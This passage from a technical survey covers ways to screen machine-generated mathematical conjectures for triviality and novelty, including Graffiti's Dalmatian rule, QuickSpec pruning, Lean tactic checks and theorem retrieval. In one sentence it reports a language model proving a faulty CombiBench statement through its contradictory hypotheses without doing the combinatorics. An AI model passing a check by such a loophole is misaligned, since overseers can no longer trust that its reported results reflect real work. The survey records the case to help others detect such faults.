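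In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran `exact?` and `aesop` on 20 candidates for major conjectures and removed none. The same two commands together removed 66% of the valid statements in the June 2025 study. The 20 candidates had already been selected for novelty and importance, and their form was far from that of a library lemma. Wong and colleagues treat the two commands as probes, not final judgments.

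*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* covers 78 conjectures about prime numbers from HypothesiX, an agent built on GPT-5. Some have easy proofs, but there is no count of them. At least one, an upper bound on the number of twin prime pairs up to x, is false. Let Q be a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. For each remainder r such that neither r nor r + 2 shares a prime factor with Q, count the primes up to x that leave remainder r on division by Q and those that leave r + 2, and keep the smaller count. Let B be the sum of the counts kept. The conjectured bound is B + 2, for every such Q and every x ≥ 7. The paper describes this as unprovable with current knowledge, but it fails for Q = 2·3·5·7·11 = 2310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13, and the numbers two away from it, 11 and 15, both share a factor with Q, so B = 0. The bound is therefore 2, but there are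 three pairs, (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13).

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Generator and subject | What the count covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onda and colleagues | o3, variations on 40 Mathlib files | Valid statements matching Mathlib or earlier output | 6,820 of 10,950 (62%) |
| Onda and colleagues | As above | Remaining statements that aesop proves | 354 of 4,130 (9%) |
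| Chuharski and colleagues | Three models, solubilizers | Repeats | 337 of 757 (45%) |
| Chuharski and colleagues | As above | Distinct conjectures that an expert found in the literature | 1 of 420 (0.2%) |
| Kasaura and colleagues | o3, three topological properties | Proved theorems that o3 can prove again from definitions | 1,935 of 2,123 (91%) |
| Pastorek | Graffiti3, graph properties | Known results among the 100 top-ranked survivors | 49 of 100 (49%) |
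| Wong and colleagues | Language-model pipeline, major conjectures | Preselected candidates that exact? or aesop proves | 0 of 20 (0%) |

These seven percentages average about 37%, but the differences in prompts alone make that average meaningless. Asking for slight variations on library theorems encourages near-copies, particularly when each round starts from the output of the last. Chuharski and colleagues instead added refuted conjectures to the prompt so that the models would try something else. Even with similar prompts, 62% of GPT-4o's output and 66% of Claude's were repeats, compared with 5% of Gemini's.

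Filters also differ in what they count as new. Njåstad's theorem passes as new under `exact?`, although it was published in 1965. GPT-4o's conjectures about prime-sized solubilizers seem new unless the search covers stronger theorems as well as identical statements. A reported rate of "novel" output is therefore hard to use without knowing which test produced it.

A rate can depend as much on the denominator as on the generator. The 40 solubilizer conjectures without a counterexample are 5% of all the output, 10% of the distinct conjectures and 27% of the 149 whose code ran. Someone planning a screen could use the rate from the study closest to their own set-up as a rough guess, then label a sample of their own output.

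Nobody has measured well how much generated output is already known in the informal literature (ordinary papers and books). The expert who checked the solubilizer conjectures had only a handful of papers to compare them with, and still appears to have missed special cases. Pastorek's filter detects a known result only if it follows from the 559 relations on its list, and Kasaura and colleagues looked for one chosen theorem. The Erdős problems provide some rates, but only for questions that people had listed as open, which differ greatly from a generator's raw output. A good measurement would need a random sample of true, nontrivial generated statements, and specialists with enough time to search for each one under other names and as a special case of a stronger result.

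## Pruning trivial statements while they are being generated

A conjecture generator can compare each new statement with its earlier output and drop any that adds nothing. This takes little work because it needs neither a proof assistant nor a literature search. However, it misses trivial statements that are not redundant.

### Graffiti's early deletion rules

Fajtlowicz wrote in the mid-1980s that more than half of Graffiti consisted of rules for the "deletion of trivial and otherwise noninteresting but true conjectures". DeLaVina, a student of Fajtlowicz who worked on the program in the early 1990s, describes the main rules in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*.

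The rule irin deleted inequalities that followed from others by transitivity, such as a ≤ c when a ≤ b and b ≤ c were given. Another rule, cncl, compared terms on opposite sides of an inequality. It would delete "the minimum degree is at most the maximum degree plus the radius", because the minimum degree (the fewest edges at any vertex) never exceeds the maximum. When each side had two terms, cncl could delete informative inequalities. Even if a ≤ c always holds, a + b ≤ c + d may be informative, because b may be larger than d.

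The echo rule screened for needless conditions. For example, it accepted an inequality about triangle-free graphs only if the inequality failed for some stored graph in a wider class, such as all simple graphs. Colton's HR looked for the same defect by trying to prove the stronger statement instead of checking examples.

These rules still left too many conjectures. Fajtlowicz held some back, partly to avoid announcing too many that were true but trivial. An early version of the program had the nickname "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the poem in which enchanted brooms fetch water until the house floods. In *Automated Conjecturing I*, Larson and Van Cleemput (2015) credit a rule that Fajtlowicz added in the early 1990s with solving the problem.

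### The Dalmatian rule

Suppose the program is looking for upper bounds on some property. Under the Dalmatian rule, a proposed bound must pass two tests:

1. **Truth:** the bound holds for every stored object.
2. **Significance:** for at least one stored object, the bound is strictly smaller than every bound already in the store.

For lower bounds, "smaller" becomes "larger". Fajtlowicz's description, which *The Optimist* (2024) quotes, puts the significance test first, but the order affects only the running time. The *Dalmatian Acceptance Heuristic* page in TxGraffiti's documentation traces the name to the dog's spots, because a bound must hold everywhere and stand out in at least one spot.

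The table below gives three graphs and three candidate upper bounds on the independence number α. Here n is the number of vertices, μ the matching number and δ the minimum degree.

| Graph | α | n − μ | n − 1 | n − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path on four vertices | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The program considers the candidates from left to right:

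1. The bound α ≤ n − μ holds in every row. The store is empty, so the program keeps it.
2. The bound α ≤ n − 1 also holds, but n − 1 is never smaller than n − μ. The program rejects it.
3. The bound α ≤ n − δ holds and gives 1 for the triangle, where n − μ gives 2. The program keeps it.

The rejection is correct, since μ is at least 1 in any graph with an edge, so the second bound follows from the first.

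The rule also rejects a bound that follows from several others combined but from none of them alone. The average of the two stored bounds, n − (μ + δ)/2, gives 2.5, 1.5 and 3. It is tighter than n − μ on the triangle and tighter than n − δ on the path, but it is never tighter than both on the same graph, so the rule rejects it.

For each of the three graphs, the smaller stored bound now equals α, so no further bound can pass both tests. *Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data* (2020) uses this as its stopping condition.

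Both surviving bounds are trivial. An independent set contains at most one end of each matching edge, so it leaves out at least μ vertices. It also leaves out all the neighbours of any vertex it contains, and every vertex has at least δ neighbours. The rule removed a repetition, but a reviewer would still have to delete both remaining bounds.

If n − 1 had come first, it would have entered the store. Larson and Van Cleemput therefore also delete stored bounds that later ones make superfluous. Each remaining bound is then the best for at least one object, so the store cannot hold more conjectures than objects. That limit helps with three graphs, but not much with the million or more that DeLaVina often used in a later program, Graffiti.pc.

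When few objects are stored, the rule can keep a false bound. Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate the rule by looking for lower bounds on π(x), the number of primes up to x, with only 5 and 16 stored. Of nine candidates, five are false for 5 or 16, one adds nothing, and two are displaced by later bounds. The remaining bound is that π(x) is at least the number of distinct prime factors of x plus the number of its divisors. This is exact for both stored numbers (1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 5 = 6) but false for x = 2, where the sum is 3 and there is only one prime up to 2. One of the displaced bounds, that x has at most π(x) distinct prime factors, is true for every x but trivial, because each prime factor of x is a prime no larger than x.

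### Entering known theorems

Larson and Van Cleemput also implemented a suggestion by the number theorist Barry Mazur to put known theorems in the store before the search begins. If a user enters α ≤ n − μ and α ≤ n − δ, the program rejects α ≤ n − 1 even if it is the first candidate. On the three graphs above, the program then outputs nothing.

To get new conjectures, the user must add an object for which the known theorems give the wrong value. One such object is the cycle on five vertices, which has α = 2, while both theorems give 3. After it is added, the program can accept only bounds that give less than 3 for this cycle, since the theorems are already exact for the other graphs.

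Larson and Van Cleemput say that this guarantees statements "not implied by existing mathematical knowledge". The claim is too strong, because nobody can enter all of mathematics and because the program can accept one-line consequences of the theorems that were entered. Suppose the stored objects are regular graphs and the user enters the known theorem α ≤ n/2. For the five-cycle, this gives a bound of 2.5. Since α is a whole number, the bound can be rounded down to 2, which is better. A program with a rounding operation would therefore accept α ≤ ⌊n/2⌋ as significant.

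A rejection doesn't show that a bound is redundant either. With only the first three graphs in the store, the program would reject every further bound, including one that was exact for the five-cycle. There is some evidence that the rule doesn't discard the best conjectures. Two of Graffiti's most famous conjectures, which predate the rule, state that in a connected graph α is at least the average distance between vertices, which Fan Chung proved, and at least the radius, which Erdős, Saks and Sós proved. A later program with the Dalmatian rule produced both again. However, people already knew these two conjectures were good, so they show little about what else the rule discards.

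### TxGraffiti and Graffiti3

TxGraffiti's code compares a new upper bound only with stored bounds that have the same hypothesis and the same left-hand side. If the store contains "α ≤ n − μ in every graph", this test alone will not block "α ≤ n − μ in every bipartite graph". The program needs a separate check to block it, such as Graffiti's echo.

FirstPrinciples describes a variant that counts the cases where a bound is exact, a count Davila calls the touch number. TxGraffiti favours bounds with high touch numbers and suppresses any bound that adds no new exact cases. In the table, n − 1 is exact only for the star, where n − μ is also exact, so the variant would remove n − 1 too. The two rules can still disagree. A bound that gave 2.5 for the five-cycle could pass the original test because it improves on 3, but the variant could drop it because it is not exact there.

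Favouring exact bounds also favours classical ones, as Pastorek's top 100 conjectures from Graffiti3 showed. Pastorek filtered them against a list of known relations, much as Mazur suggested, but trivial claims still got through.

### Irreducible terms in QuickSpec

QuickSpec prunes earlier than Graffiti, before it has a complete statement to test. It uses each equation it finds as a rewriting rule that replaces one expression with a simpler one. Johansson and Smallbone give the example x·0 = 0. After finding this law, QuickSpec skips every expression that contains x·0, such as (x·0) + y, because the law can simplify it.

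A rule that rewrites x + y as y + x could be applied again and again, swapping the terms forever. Rewriting systems avoid this by fixing an order on expressions and swapping terms only if the result comes earlier in that order. For example, (x·y) + z = z + (x·y) is an instance of commutativity, and if the order puts shorter terms first, its left side reduces to its right. QuickSpec discards the left side as reducible, so the equation never arises. The printed list of 24 arithmetic laws is consistent with this, since it contains x + 0 = x but not 0 + x = x, and gcd(x, 0) = x but not gcd(0, x) = x.

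Some redundant laws get through. The eighth law on the list, x·(y + y) = y·(x + x), follows from distributivity, since both sides expand to xy + xy, but QuickSpec didn't find distributivity until two laws later. The eleventh, x·(y + (y + y)) = y·(x + (x + x)), follows in the same way but came after distributivity. Johansson and Smallbone found a law of the same form in their experiment with Jordan algebras, a kind of non-associative algebra, and explain that QuickSpec could not prove it from the others. Three of the first eight laws in that experiment were consequences of distributivity.

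The order in which QuickSpec discovered laws also affected the octonion results. One of the two unnamed laws, x(y(yx)) = (xy)(yx), follows from the Moufang identity x((yz)x) = (xy)(zx) by setting z = y and then replacing (yy)x with y(yx), which another law on the list allows. In an earlier run with a different term order, QuickSpec found the Moufang identity first and pruned the weaker law.

Pruning by rewriting is safer than the Dalmatian rule in one respect, because it removes only statements that follow from equations already found. But it also removes consequences that take many rewriting steps to derive, even if a reader would have found them surprising. Johansson and Smallbone say that the search becomes unmanageable with libraries of 30 or more functions, or with terms larger than about size 9.

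### Feeding earlier output back to a language model

A language model that receives the same prompt twice has no record of its first answer. The surrounding program must store the earlier statements, then either include them in the next prompt or check new statements against them.

Listing earlier conjectures in the prompt is an easy but unreliable way to prevent repetition. GPT-4o and Claude kept repeating themselves even though Chuharski and colleagues' prompts listed refuted conjectures. A list of all earlier conjectures might have worked better, since a list of refuted ones cannot help a model avoid repeating the others. But for a generator with thousands of outputs, the full list would make the prompt very long.

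A mechanical check doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In Onda and colleagues' loop, Lean's `exact?` tactic compared each statement with Mathlib and with o3's earlier, unproved statements. This catches direct special cases. It also catches repeats with renamed variables, because Lean ignores variable names when it matches statements. It can miss a restatement that takes several steps to derive.

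Using unproved output this way can remove true statements. Suppose a model generates the false conjecture that the intersection of two semi-open sets is semi-open. The intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are a counterexample, because both are semi-open but their intersection is the single point 1, which has no interior. The model might later generate the true conjecture that the intersection of a semi-open set and an open set is semi-open. Since every open set is semi-open, a check that assumed the false statement could remove the true one as a special case.

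The Dalmatian rule carries the same risk. In the π(x) example, the false bound was exact for both stored numbers and so blocked every other bound. The remedy is to add the counterexample to the store and run the search again, as FirstPrinciples describes for TxGraffiti.

### The limit in *Flood and Harvest*

Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, using better pruning rules to reduce a generator's trivial output to a finite amount can have a serious drawback.

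The model has a set of valid statements, and a perfect proof checker decides whether a statement belongs to it. Some valid statements are valuable, but the generator never sees the list of valuable ones. It sees only a record, which stands for the literature and contains a share s of them. (Li and colleagues write α for this share.) An imagined opponent reveals one recorded statement per round, in any order, and the generator then outputs one new statement. Each output has one of three types:

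- a hallucination, which is not valid;
- a triviality, which is valid but not valuable;
- a valuable statement that the record has not yet revealed.

Coverage is the share of valuable statements that the generator ever outputs. More precisely, it is the limit of this share among the first N valuable statements, in a fixed order, as N grows without bound.

The main result concerns the "tight family", which uses whole numbers in place of statements. In the construction for s = 0.6, every whole number is valid. The valuable numbers are those ending in 2, 6 or 8 in the narrow case, and all even numbers in the wide case. The opponent reveals only numbers ending in 2, 6 or 8, which are all of the valuable numbers in the narrow case and 60% of them in the wide case. The generator receives the same record in both cases, so it must produce the same output.

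The opponent can limit the generator to half of the recorded numbers. In most rounds, the opponent reveals the smallest number ending in 2, 6 or 8 that neither side has used. Each side uses one number per round, so the generator outputs only about half of these numbers before the opponent reveals them. Occasionally the opponent reveals a number that the generator has already output, which keeps the record complete without changing the generator's share.

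Numbers ending in 0 or 4 are trivial in the narrow case and valuable in the wide case. A generator that must not output infinitely many trivialities in any case can therefore output only finitely many of these numbers. In the wide case, its coverage is at most s/2, which is half of 0.6, or 0.3.

If infinitely many trivialities are allowed, the generator can output the smallest unused even number in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and compete for the recorded numbers as before in the other rounds. The opponent never reveals a number ending in 0 or 4, so each one stays available until the generator reaches it. In the wide case, the generator eventually covers all of these numbers, which are 40% of the valuable ones, plus half of the other 60%, for a total of 0.7, or 1 − s/2. No generator can guarantee more. After a million rounds, only 1,000 outputs, or 0.1% of the total, have come from the square-numbered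 rounds, and this share keeps shrinking.

In the wide case, the generator achieves high coverage without producing any trivialities, because all its outputs are even. It produces infinitely many trivialities only in the narrow case, where the record already lists everything valuable, because it cannot determine which case holds. The proof therefore shows that a generator that guarantees coverage above s/2 must produce infinitely many trivialities in at least one possible case. This is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that covering unrecorded valuable mathematics requires an infinite stream of trivialities.

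That conclusion depends heavily on the generator never learning that a statement is worthless. In the example, a reviewer could tell the generator whether 4 is valuable. The generator would then know which case it was in and, after at most one triviality, could reach 70% in the wide case or half of the valuable numbers in the narrow case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that negative examples would overturn a related result in their paper. They also construct a more structured family in which a single recorded example rules out every smaller candidate set. In that family, if the record eventually lists every valuable statement, a generator can learn to propose all the valuable statements not yet revealed and no trivial ones.

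The model also fixes the set of valuable statements in advance, but an easy inequality can become valuable when someone finds a use for it, as in Claude's proof about the zeta function. Mathematicians also don't publish theorems in an order designed to beat a generator, and with a less adversarial order, a generator could reach more than half of the recorded statements first.

The results hold only in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. In a simulation with s = 1/3, the generator needed 45 million rounds to cover 83.17% of the first 10,000 valuable numbers, close to the theoretical limit of 83.33%. Two thirds of those numbers, about 6,667, were never in the record, and the generator reaches the last of them only around round 6,667², or 44 million. A real program stops after finitely many outputs, so it always produces finitely many trivial statements, and its coverage of an infinite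 set is zero. The theorem therefore gives no minimum for the share of trivial statements in an actual run.

Li and colleagues advise keeping an archive of everything the generator outputs and filtering it into a separate list for readers. This makes sense even without the theorem, since an archive would let a Dalmatian program recover bounds it had rejected because of a conjecture later shown to be false.

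## Testing statements with a proof assistant

Pruning removes repetition, but a list without repeats can still consist entirely of easy statements, like the two bounds on α that survived the Dalmatian rule. A proof assistant can test each remaining statement on its own. In Lean, the procedure has five steps:

1. Formalise the statement, and have someone compare the Lean version with the original.
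2. Check that something can satisfy the hypotheses, either by exhibiting an example or by trying to derive a contradiction from them.
3. Try to refute the statement.
4. Run cheap tactics on it, fastest first, each with a time limit.
5. Search Mathlib with `exact?`, then with a semantic search engine.

The tactics come late because their results mean little if the Lean statement is wrong. A vacuous statement is often easy to prove and so looks trivial, while a false statement with satisfiable hypotheses looks hard because no tactic can prove it.

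### Files that compile without stating the theorem

Lean rejects badly formed statements but accepts well-formed ones that mean the wrong thing. While building AViD, Porto ran into five versions of this problem. Each time Porto tightened the checks or the prompt, a different kind of bad file got through:

1. The file was empty. This happened with all five files in the first run, and all five compiled.
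2. A definition was a placeholder. One paper was about congruent numbers, whole numbers that are the area of a right-angled triangle with rational sides (6 is one, from the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5). The Lean file defined "congruent number" as True.
3. The definition was correct, but the theorem was missing.
4. A definition contained `sorry`, the word Lean accepts in place of a missing proof or construction.
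5. The file stated only one direction of an "if and only if".

To solve the fourth problem, the check must look at where `sorry` occurs in a file. It can't reject every file that contains the word, because the Lean version of an unproved conjecture has to end in `sorry`.

Simple text searches can find some of these faults. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, searches for eleven suspicious patterns, such as "there is an x with x = x" and a definition that consists only of `sorry`. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write theorems whose conclusion was `True`, while GPT-5 tended to write empty existence claims. But these searches cannot detect that half of an equivalence is missing, because the remaining half looks normal.

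Someone therefore has to read the Lean statements. Porto did this for ten papers. Five had been withdrawn by their authors because the results were already known, and the other five were controls from the same fields and similar years. Three papers could not be audited because one withdrawn paper's translation did not compile and two controls had statements with more nested cases than the model could handle. The remaining four translations of withdrawn papers were faithful, but the remaining three translations of controls were not. One control's translation had `sorry` in its central definition, and another had lost half of an equivalence. The third, about random networks, defined the event it was meant to study as one that always happens.

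If the three bad translations had fallen at random among the seven papers, the chance that all three were controls would have been 1 in 35. Porto offers two better explanations. The controls may have had harder statements, since Porto had not matched them for difficulty. Porto also admits a selection bias, because the translating model, Qwen 3.7-max, had won a comparison of four models by succeeding on the same five withdrawn papers. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the audit was not blind. Seven files are also too few to estimate an error rate. They do show that a compilation rate can be misleading, since seven of the ten papers produced a file that compiled but only four produced the right statement.

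A bad translation can make a nontrivial statement look trivial, or a trivial one look nontrivial. If the translation drops the hard direction of an equivalence, `simp` may be able to prove what remains. If it drops a hypothesis, the statement may become false and therefore unprovable.

### Contradictory hypotheses

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a vacuous statement from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The original problem is about an infinite repeating word in the letters a and b whose minimal period is greater than 2ⁿ. "Minimal" means that no smaller positive number is a period, but the Lean version also required that 0 not be a period. Every word has period 0, because shifting it by no places changes nothing, so no word satisfied the hypotheses. A language model used this contradiction to prove the statement without any combinatorics. The current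 version of CombiBench no longer has this error.

Replacing the conclusion with False and running the tactics again can catch such an error. If one of them succeeds, the hypotheses are inconsistent. Lean's `contradiction` tactic detects obvious contradictions, such as a hypothesis p together with "not p", or the hypothesis 2 + 2 = 3. Less obvious ones require a stronger tactic or a prover.

The other way is to find an example that satisfies every hypothesis. For the CombiBench problem with n = 1, a reviewer could try to prove in Lean that the word aabaab…, which has minimal period 3, is such an example. The proof would get stuck at the claim that 0 is not a period, which is where the mistake is. A successful example proves that the statement is not vacuous, which a failed search for a contradiction does not.

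*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a further test for statements that someone has already proved. A program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and checks whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The project added this test after an error in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, taken from a standard reference work on special functions. An English translation of the Lean version had passed as faithful, but the hypotheses about the order and completeness of the zeros could not all hold.

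This test can miss a vacuous statement too. Suppose the conclusion is "A and B", and the proof splits it into two parts and derives a contradiction in each. The splitting step fails when an arbitrary proposition replaces the conclusion, so the proof stops compiling even though the hypotheses are contradictory.

### False statements

Lean's `plausible` tactic looks for counterexamples by testing generated values. An example in the Lean community's documentation tests the claim that if a list of natural numbers contains a number below 3, then every number in the list is below 5. The tactic refutes this with the list `[1, 28]`.

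If `plausible` finds no counterexample in 100 tests, it closes the goal without proving the statement. It should therefore not be among the tactics used to test for triviality, because any statement that passes 100 tests would look trivial, including famous open problems. Lean issues a warning in such cases, but a script that checks only for errors will miss it.

A prover can also refute a statement by proving its negation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a case from a Project Numina problem collection in which translation models produced 19.7% of the Lean statements. The prover proved the negation of a faulty statement, which claimed that four distinct primes below 100, subject to some further conditions, never add up to 190. Such a refutation also rules out vacuity, because a counterexample must satisfy all the hypotheses.

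People sometimes have to find the counterexample themselves. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, found three false goals that had survived several rounds of review by the AI that wrote them. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which is valid only if the curve never rises above the rectangle. The AI kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The project advises people to review every statement before attempting a proof, and to recheck the statement if a `sorry` persists. In screening, too, a conjecture that no prover can prove may be deep or may contain a typo.

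Isabelle's counterexample finders, Quickcheck and Nitpick, can be part of a test for usefulness. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a search for lemmas that would help to prove a difficult theorem. The search keeps a candidate if the tactic `fastforce` can prove the theorem with the candidate's help, then removes candidates that the counterexample finders refute. The refutation step is necessary because a contradictory lemma would help to prove any theorem. The `fastforce` step also removes tautologies if the tactic cannot prove the theorem alone, because a tautology adds nothing to what the tactic can already do.

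### What each tactic tries

AViD uses the first six tactics in this table to test for triviality, in the order shown, and `exact?` to search the library:

| Tactic | What it tries | A statement it proves |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | Runs a yes-or-no procedure that Lean has for the statement | 2 + 2 ≠ 5 |
| `norm_num` | Calculates with explicit numbers and simplifies | (7 − 2)/(2·3) < 1 + 2/3² |
| `simp` | Rewrites using lemmas that the library marks as simplifications | (if True then x + 2 else 3) = x + 2 |
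| `omega` | Solves linear problems about whole numbers | If x < y and y < x + 2, then y = x + 1 |
| `tauto` | Takes apart "and", "or" and "if and only if" | If p and q, then q and p |
| `aesop` | Searches for a combination of registered rules, including simplification | The sum of four even numbers is even |
| `exact?` | Looks for a library theorem that settles the statement | x < x + 1 |

The `decide` tactic can check 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by calculation, but it cannot check a claim about every natural number by trying them all. The `omega` tactic can prove such claims if they involve only addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and comparisons. It generally cannot handle a product of two variables.

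Porto allows ten seconds for each of the first five tactics, 30 for `aesop` and 15 for `exact?`. The six triviality tactics can therefore take up to 80 seconds on a statement they fail to prove, or about 22 hours on a thousand such statements with one process. These limits assume that Mathlib is already in memory. Loading it separately for each tactic takes longer than most of the attempts, so it is better to load it once.

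The order in which tactics are tried affects which one is credited with a proof. In Porto's test, `decide` proved one theorem, `norm_num` three and `aesop` two, while `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` proved none. But `norm_num` calls `simp` itself, so `simp` has little left to prove when it runs after `norm_num`. For example, n + 0 = n counts as a success for `norm_num`, although its proof needs only simplification.

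### AViD's test on 24 theorems

Porto assembled 26 theorems, including arithmetic facts meant to be trivial, classical theorems and deliberate traps, and ran the tactics on 24 of them. The tactics proved 6 and failed on 18. Porto counts 22 of the 24 results as correct (91.7%), with no errors among the theorems that had a clear expected answer.

The other two had none, and the tactics proved both. One was the theorem about even numbers that a language model had written when told to be original. The other was "if n is even, then n + 0 is even", which Porto had designed to test library search rather than triviality.

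The score depends heavily on Porto's labels. For instance, the tactics get credit for failing to prove that a connected graph without cycles is a tree, even though that is the definition of a tree. In an earlier run, `tauto` proved the statement because the Lean definition joined the two conditions with "and". Porto calls that result a false positive, but it was correct under the labelling rule given earlier.

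A reviewer could derive at least three more of the 18 in well under ten lines: the two easy theorems mentioned earlier (on the sum of the first n odd numbers, and on evenness and divisibility by 2) and the theorem that the sum of n even numbers is even.

With these four relabelled as trivial, the tactics proved 6 of at least 10 trivial theorems, so their recall was at most 60%. Their precision was still 100%, since all six theorems they proved are trivial. Neither figure is strong evidence of how the tactics would perform on a generator's output, because Porto assembled the set by hand instead of sampling it from one.

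The result for trees and the `aesop` result for the sum of four even numbers both depended on the translation. A screener could reduce this dependence by running the tactics on several faithful translations and accepting a success on any of them.

Porto's exception for √2 is fragile in a different way. AViD skips `norm_num` for every statement that contains the word "Irrational", even easy ones. This handles only the one shortcut that Porto noticed, and library contributors can add others at any time. The exception is unnecessary under the labelling rule, because a theorem can be both known and trivial for the chosen tactics.

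### When Lean treats two statements as the same

Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The expressions n + 0 and n are definitionally equal, meaning that unfolding definitions and calculating is enough to make them identical. The expression 0 + n also equals n for every n, but neither rule applies to it while n is unknown, so the proof takes induction.

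Text matching misses a known theorem even when the conjecture is definitionally equal to it. Suppose a generator calls a number n "balanced" if n = r + r for some r, and conjectures that the sum of two balanced numbers is balanced. Mathlib defines "even" the same way and contains the same theorem for even numbers. A text comparison finds no match because the words differ, but the two statements become identical once Lean unfolds both definitions.

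If the generator had written n = 2·r instead, unfolding would not be enough, because the proof would also need to show that r + r = 2·r. Mathlib defines "2 divides n" using the form n = 2·r, which is probably part of why Porto's tactics failed to prove that a number is even if and only if 2 divides it.

Porto describes AViD's comparison of statements as syntactic and suggests adding `isDefEq`, Lean's check for definitional equality. This would catch the first version of the balanced-number conjecture but not the second. Lean's `convert` tactic can go further, because it lines up two statements and leaves their differences to be proved. In the documentation's example, the known fact is that 2n + 1 is prime and the goal is to prove that n + n + 1 is prime. The tactic reduces this to n + n = 2n, which the algebra tactic `ring` can prove.

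None of these methods will recognise a deep reformulation. They can only remove differences of notation and small pieces of algebra.

### Searching Mathlib

According to Lean's documentation, the command `exact?` searches an index for theorems that match the shape of the statement to be proved or its symmetric form, such as b = a for a = b. It applies each theorem it finds, then tries to prove that theorem's hypotheses from the facts already available.

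When the command succeeds, it produces a proof, so nobody has to judge whether the match is close enough. Checking which theorem it used is still worthwhile, because some library entries fit almost any goal, such as the rule that A follows from "A and B". A match with one of those shows only that the statement follows by logic.

`exact?` can miss an existing theorem when a conjecture is stated using a new definition. For the balanced-number conjecture, it would look for theorems about "balanced", so a screener should unfold any new definitions first.

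Other tools accept less exact queries. The command `#loogle` finds theorems by their symbols or shape, for example everything that mentions the sine function, while `#leansearch` accepts a sentence in English. AViD uses Leandex, a similar semantic search engine. Semantic search engines can find a theorem whose Lean statement looks different from the conjecture, but they return the nearest results even when none is the same theorem.

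One of AViD's results is meaningless because the test could hardly have come out differently. The 18 theorems that the tactics had failed to prove went to Leandex, and all 18 came back as matches. Leandex gave no similarity scores, so AViD had no threshold and accepted the first result with a proof, whatever that result stated. It could report "no match" only if Leandex returned nothing usable, so an unsolved problem might well have counted as known too. Porto notes that the 18 theorems really are in Mathlib, so the verdicts may be right. Adding statements that are definitely not in Mathlib would have exposed the problem.

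A similarity threshold would help, but someone would have to choose it. A stricter method is to try to prove the conjecture from each theorem the engine returns, using `exact`, `convert` or `simp` with a short time limit. The proof must use the theorem. Otherwise, a strong enough prover could ignore the theorem and prove the conjecture from scratch, and every provable conjecture would appear to restate whatever the engine returned.

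### What stronger provers do to the test

When `decide` or `simp` proves a statement, most people would agree that it is trivial. Language-model provers now prove far harder theorems. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues on miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems, a 2021 system solved 29.2% of the test problems, while Seed-Prover later solved 243 of the 244 (99.6%). A screen that used Seed-Prover in place of `aesop` would label nearly the whole set trivial, including olympiad problems.

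The amount of computation matters as much as the prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 63.5% of the same test problems with a budget of 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each, or 204,800 in total. A theorem that needs a large part of that budget is not trivial, even though a machine proved it without help. Another system in the comparison had one attempt at each problem, limited to 100 model queries and 20 minutes, so its failure to find a proof means something different from a failure after 204,800 generations.

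Ordinary tactics change as well. `simp` becomes stronger whenever a library contributor marks another lemma for it to use. `exact?` now has options that call more powerful tactics to finish a proof, and with these on, it no longer tests only whether the library contains a theorem. Mathlib no longer supports `polyrith`, which relied on an outside web service that has closed. Onda and colleagues used Lean 4.18 and Porto used 4.29, so tactics with the same name may have differed in strength between the two studies.

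A screener should therefore fix the test before starting and report all of it:

- the Lean statement that the tactics received;
- the Lean and Mathlib versions;
- the tactics, their order and their options;
- the model version and number of attempts, if a language model is involved;
- the limit on time or computation.

Lean can also measure work in "heartbeats", which count memory allocation instead of seconds. A limit in heartbeats is easier to reproduce on a different computer, and the command `#count_heartbeats` reports how many a tactic used.

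Strong provers are still useful in a screen if the statements they prove get a separate label, such as "proved". A reviewer can then read each proof, and if it fits into ten lines, the statement is trivial even though the quick tactics missed it. For detecting vacuous and false statements, the strongest prover available is the best choice, run for as long as is practical, because the time needed to find a contradiction in the hypotheses or a disproof doesn't affect whether the statement is vacuous or false.

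## Searching the published literature for a statement

A conjecture may already be a published theorem even if no tactic proves it and `exact?` finds no match. Unlike `exact?`, a literature search doesn't prove that the theorem it finds settles the conjecture, so someone has to compare the two statements.

### How theorem retrieval works

Suppose an old paper contains the line "Theorem 4. Every such graph satisfies (2)". An earlier page explains that "such" graphs are regular with at least one edge, and that (2) is the inequality α ≤ μ. Someone searching for the inequality could easily miss this line. Theorem retrieval makes it findable in six steps:

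1. Extract the statement. TheoremSearch reads the LaTeX source of papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics. Authors mark theorems in many ways, so it tries three parsing methods in turn. Matlas starts from PDFs. It converts the pages to text, and a language model writes search patterns to suit each document's way of labelling theorems.
2. Supply the missing definitions. In Matlas, a language model notes which earlier statements each one depends on. It then rewrites the statements in order, starting with those that depend on nothing. By the time it reaches Theorem 4, the meaning of "such graph" is ready to insert. TheoremSearch has no such step, but it can show the model in the next step the paper's abstract or introduction.
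3. Describe the statement in plain language. For Theorem 4, TheoremSearch's language model might write "In a regular graph with at least one edge, no independent set is larger than the largest matching". Matlas skips this step and uses the expanded statement.
4. Embed the text as a list of numbers. Both engines use the same model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.
5. Retrieve candidates. The engine ranks the stored statements by their cosine similarity to the query, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. TheoremSearch saves time by first comparing rough versions with one bit per number. It then ranks the best few hundred by their full lists. A search takes about three seconds.
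6. Compare the candidates with the conjecture. A person or a model judge does this, because similarity alone is a poor guide.

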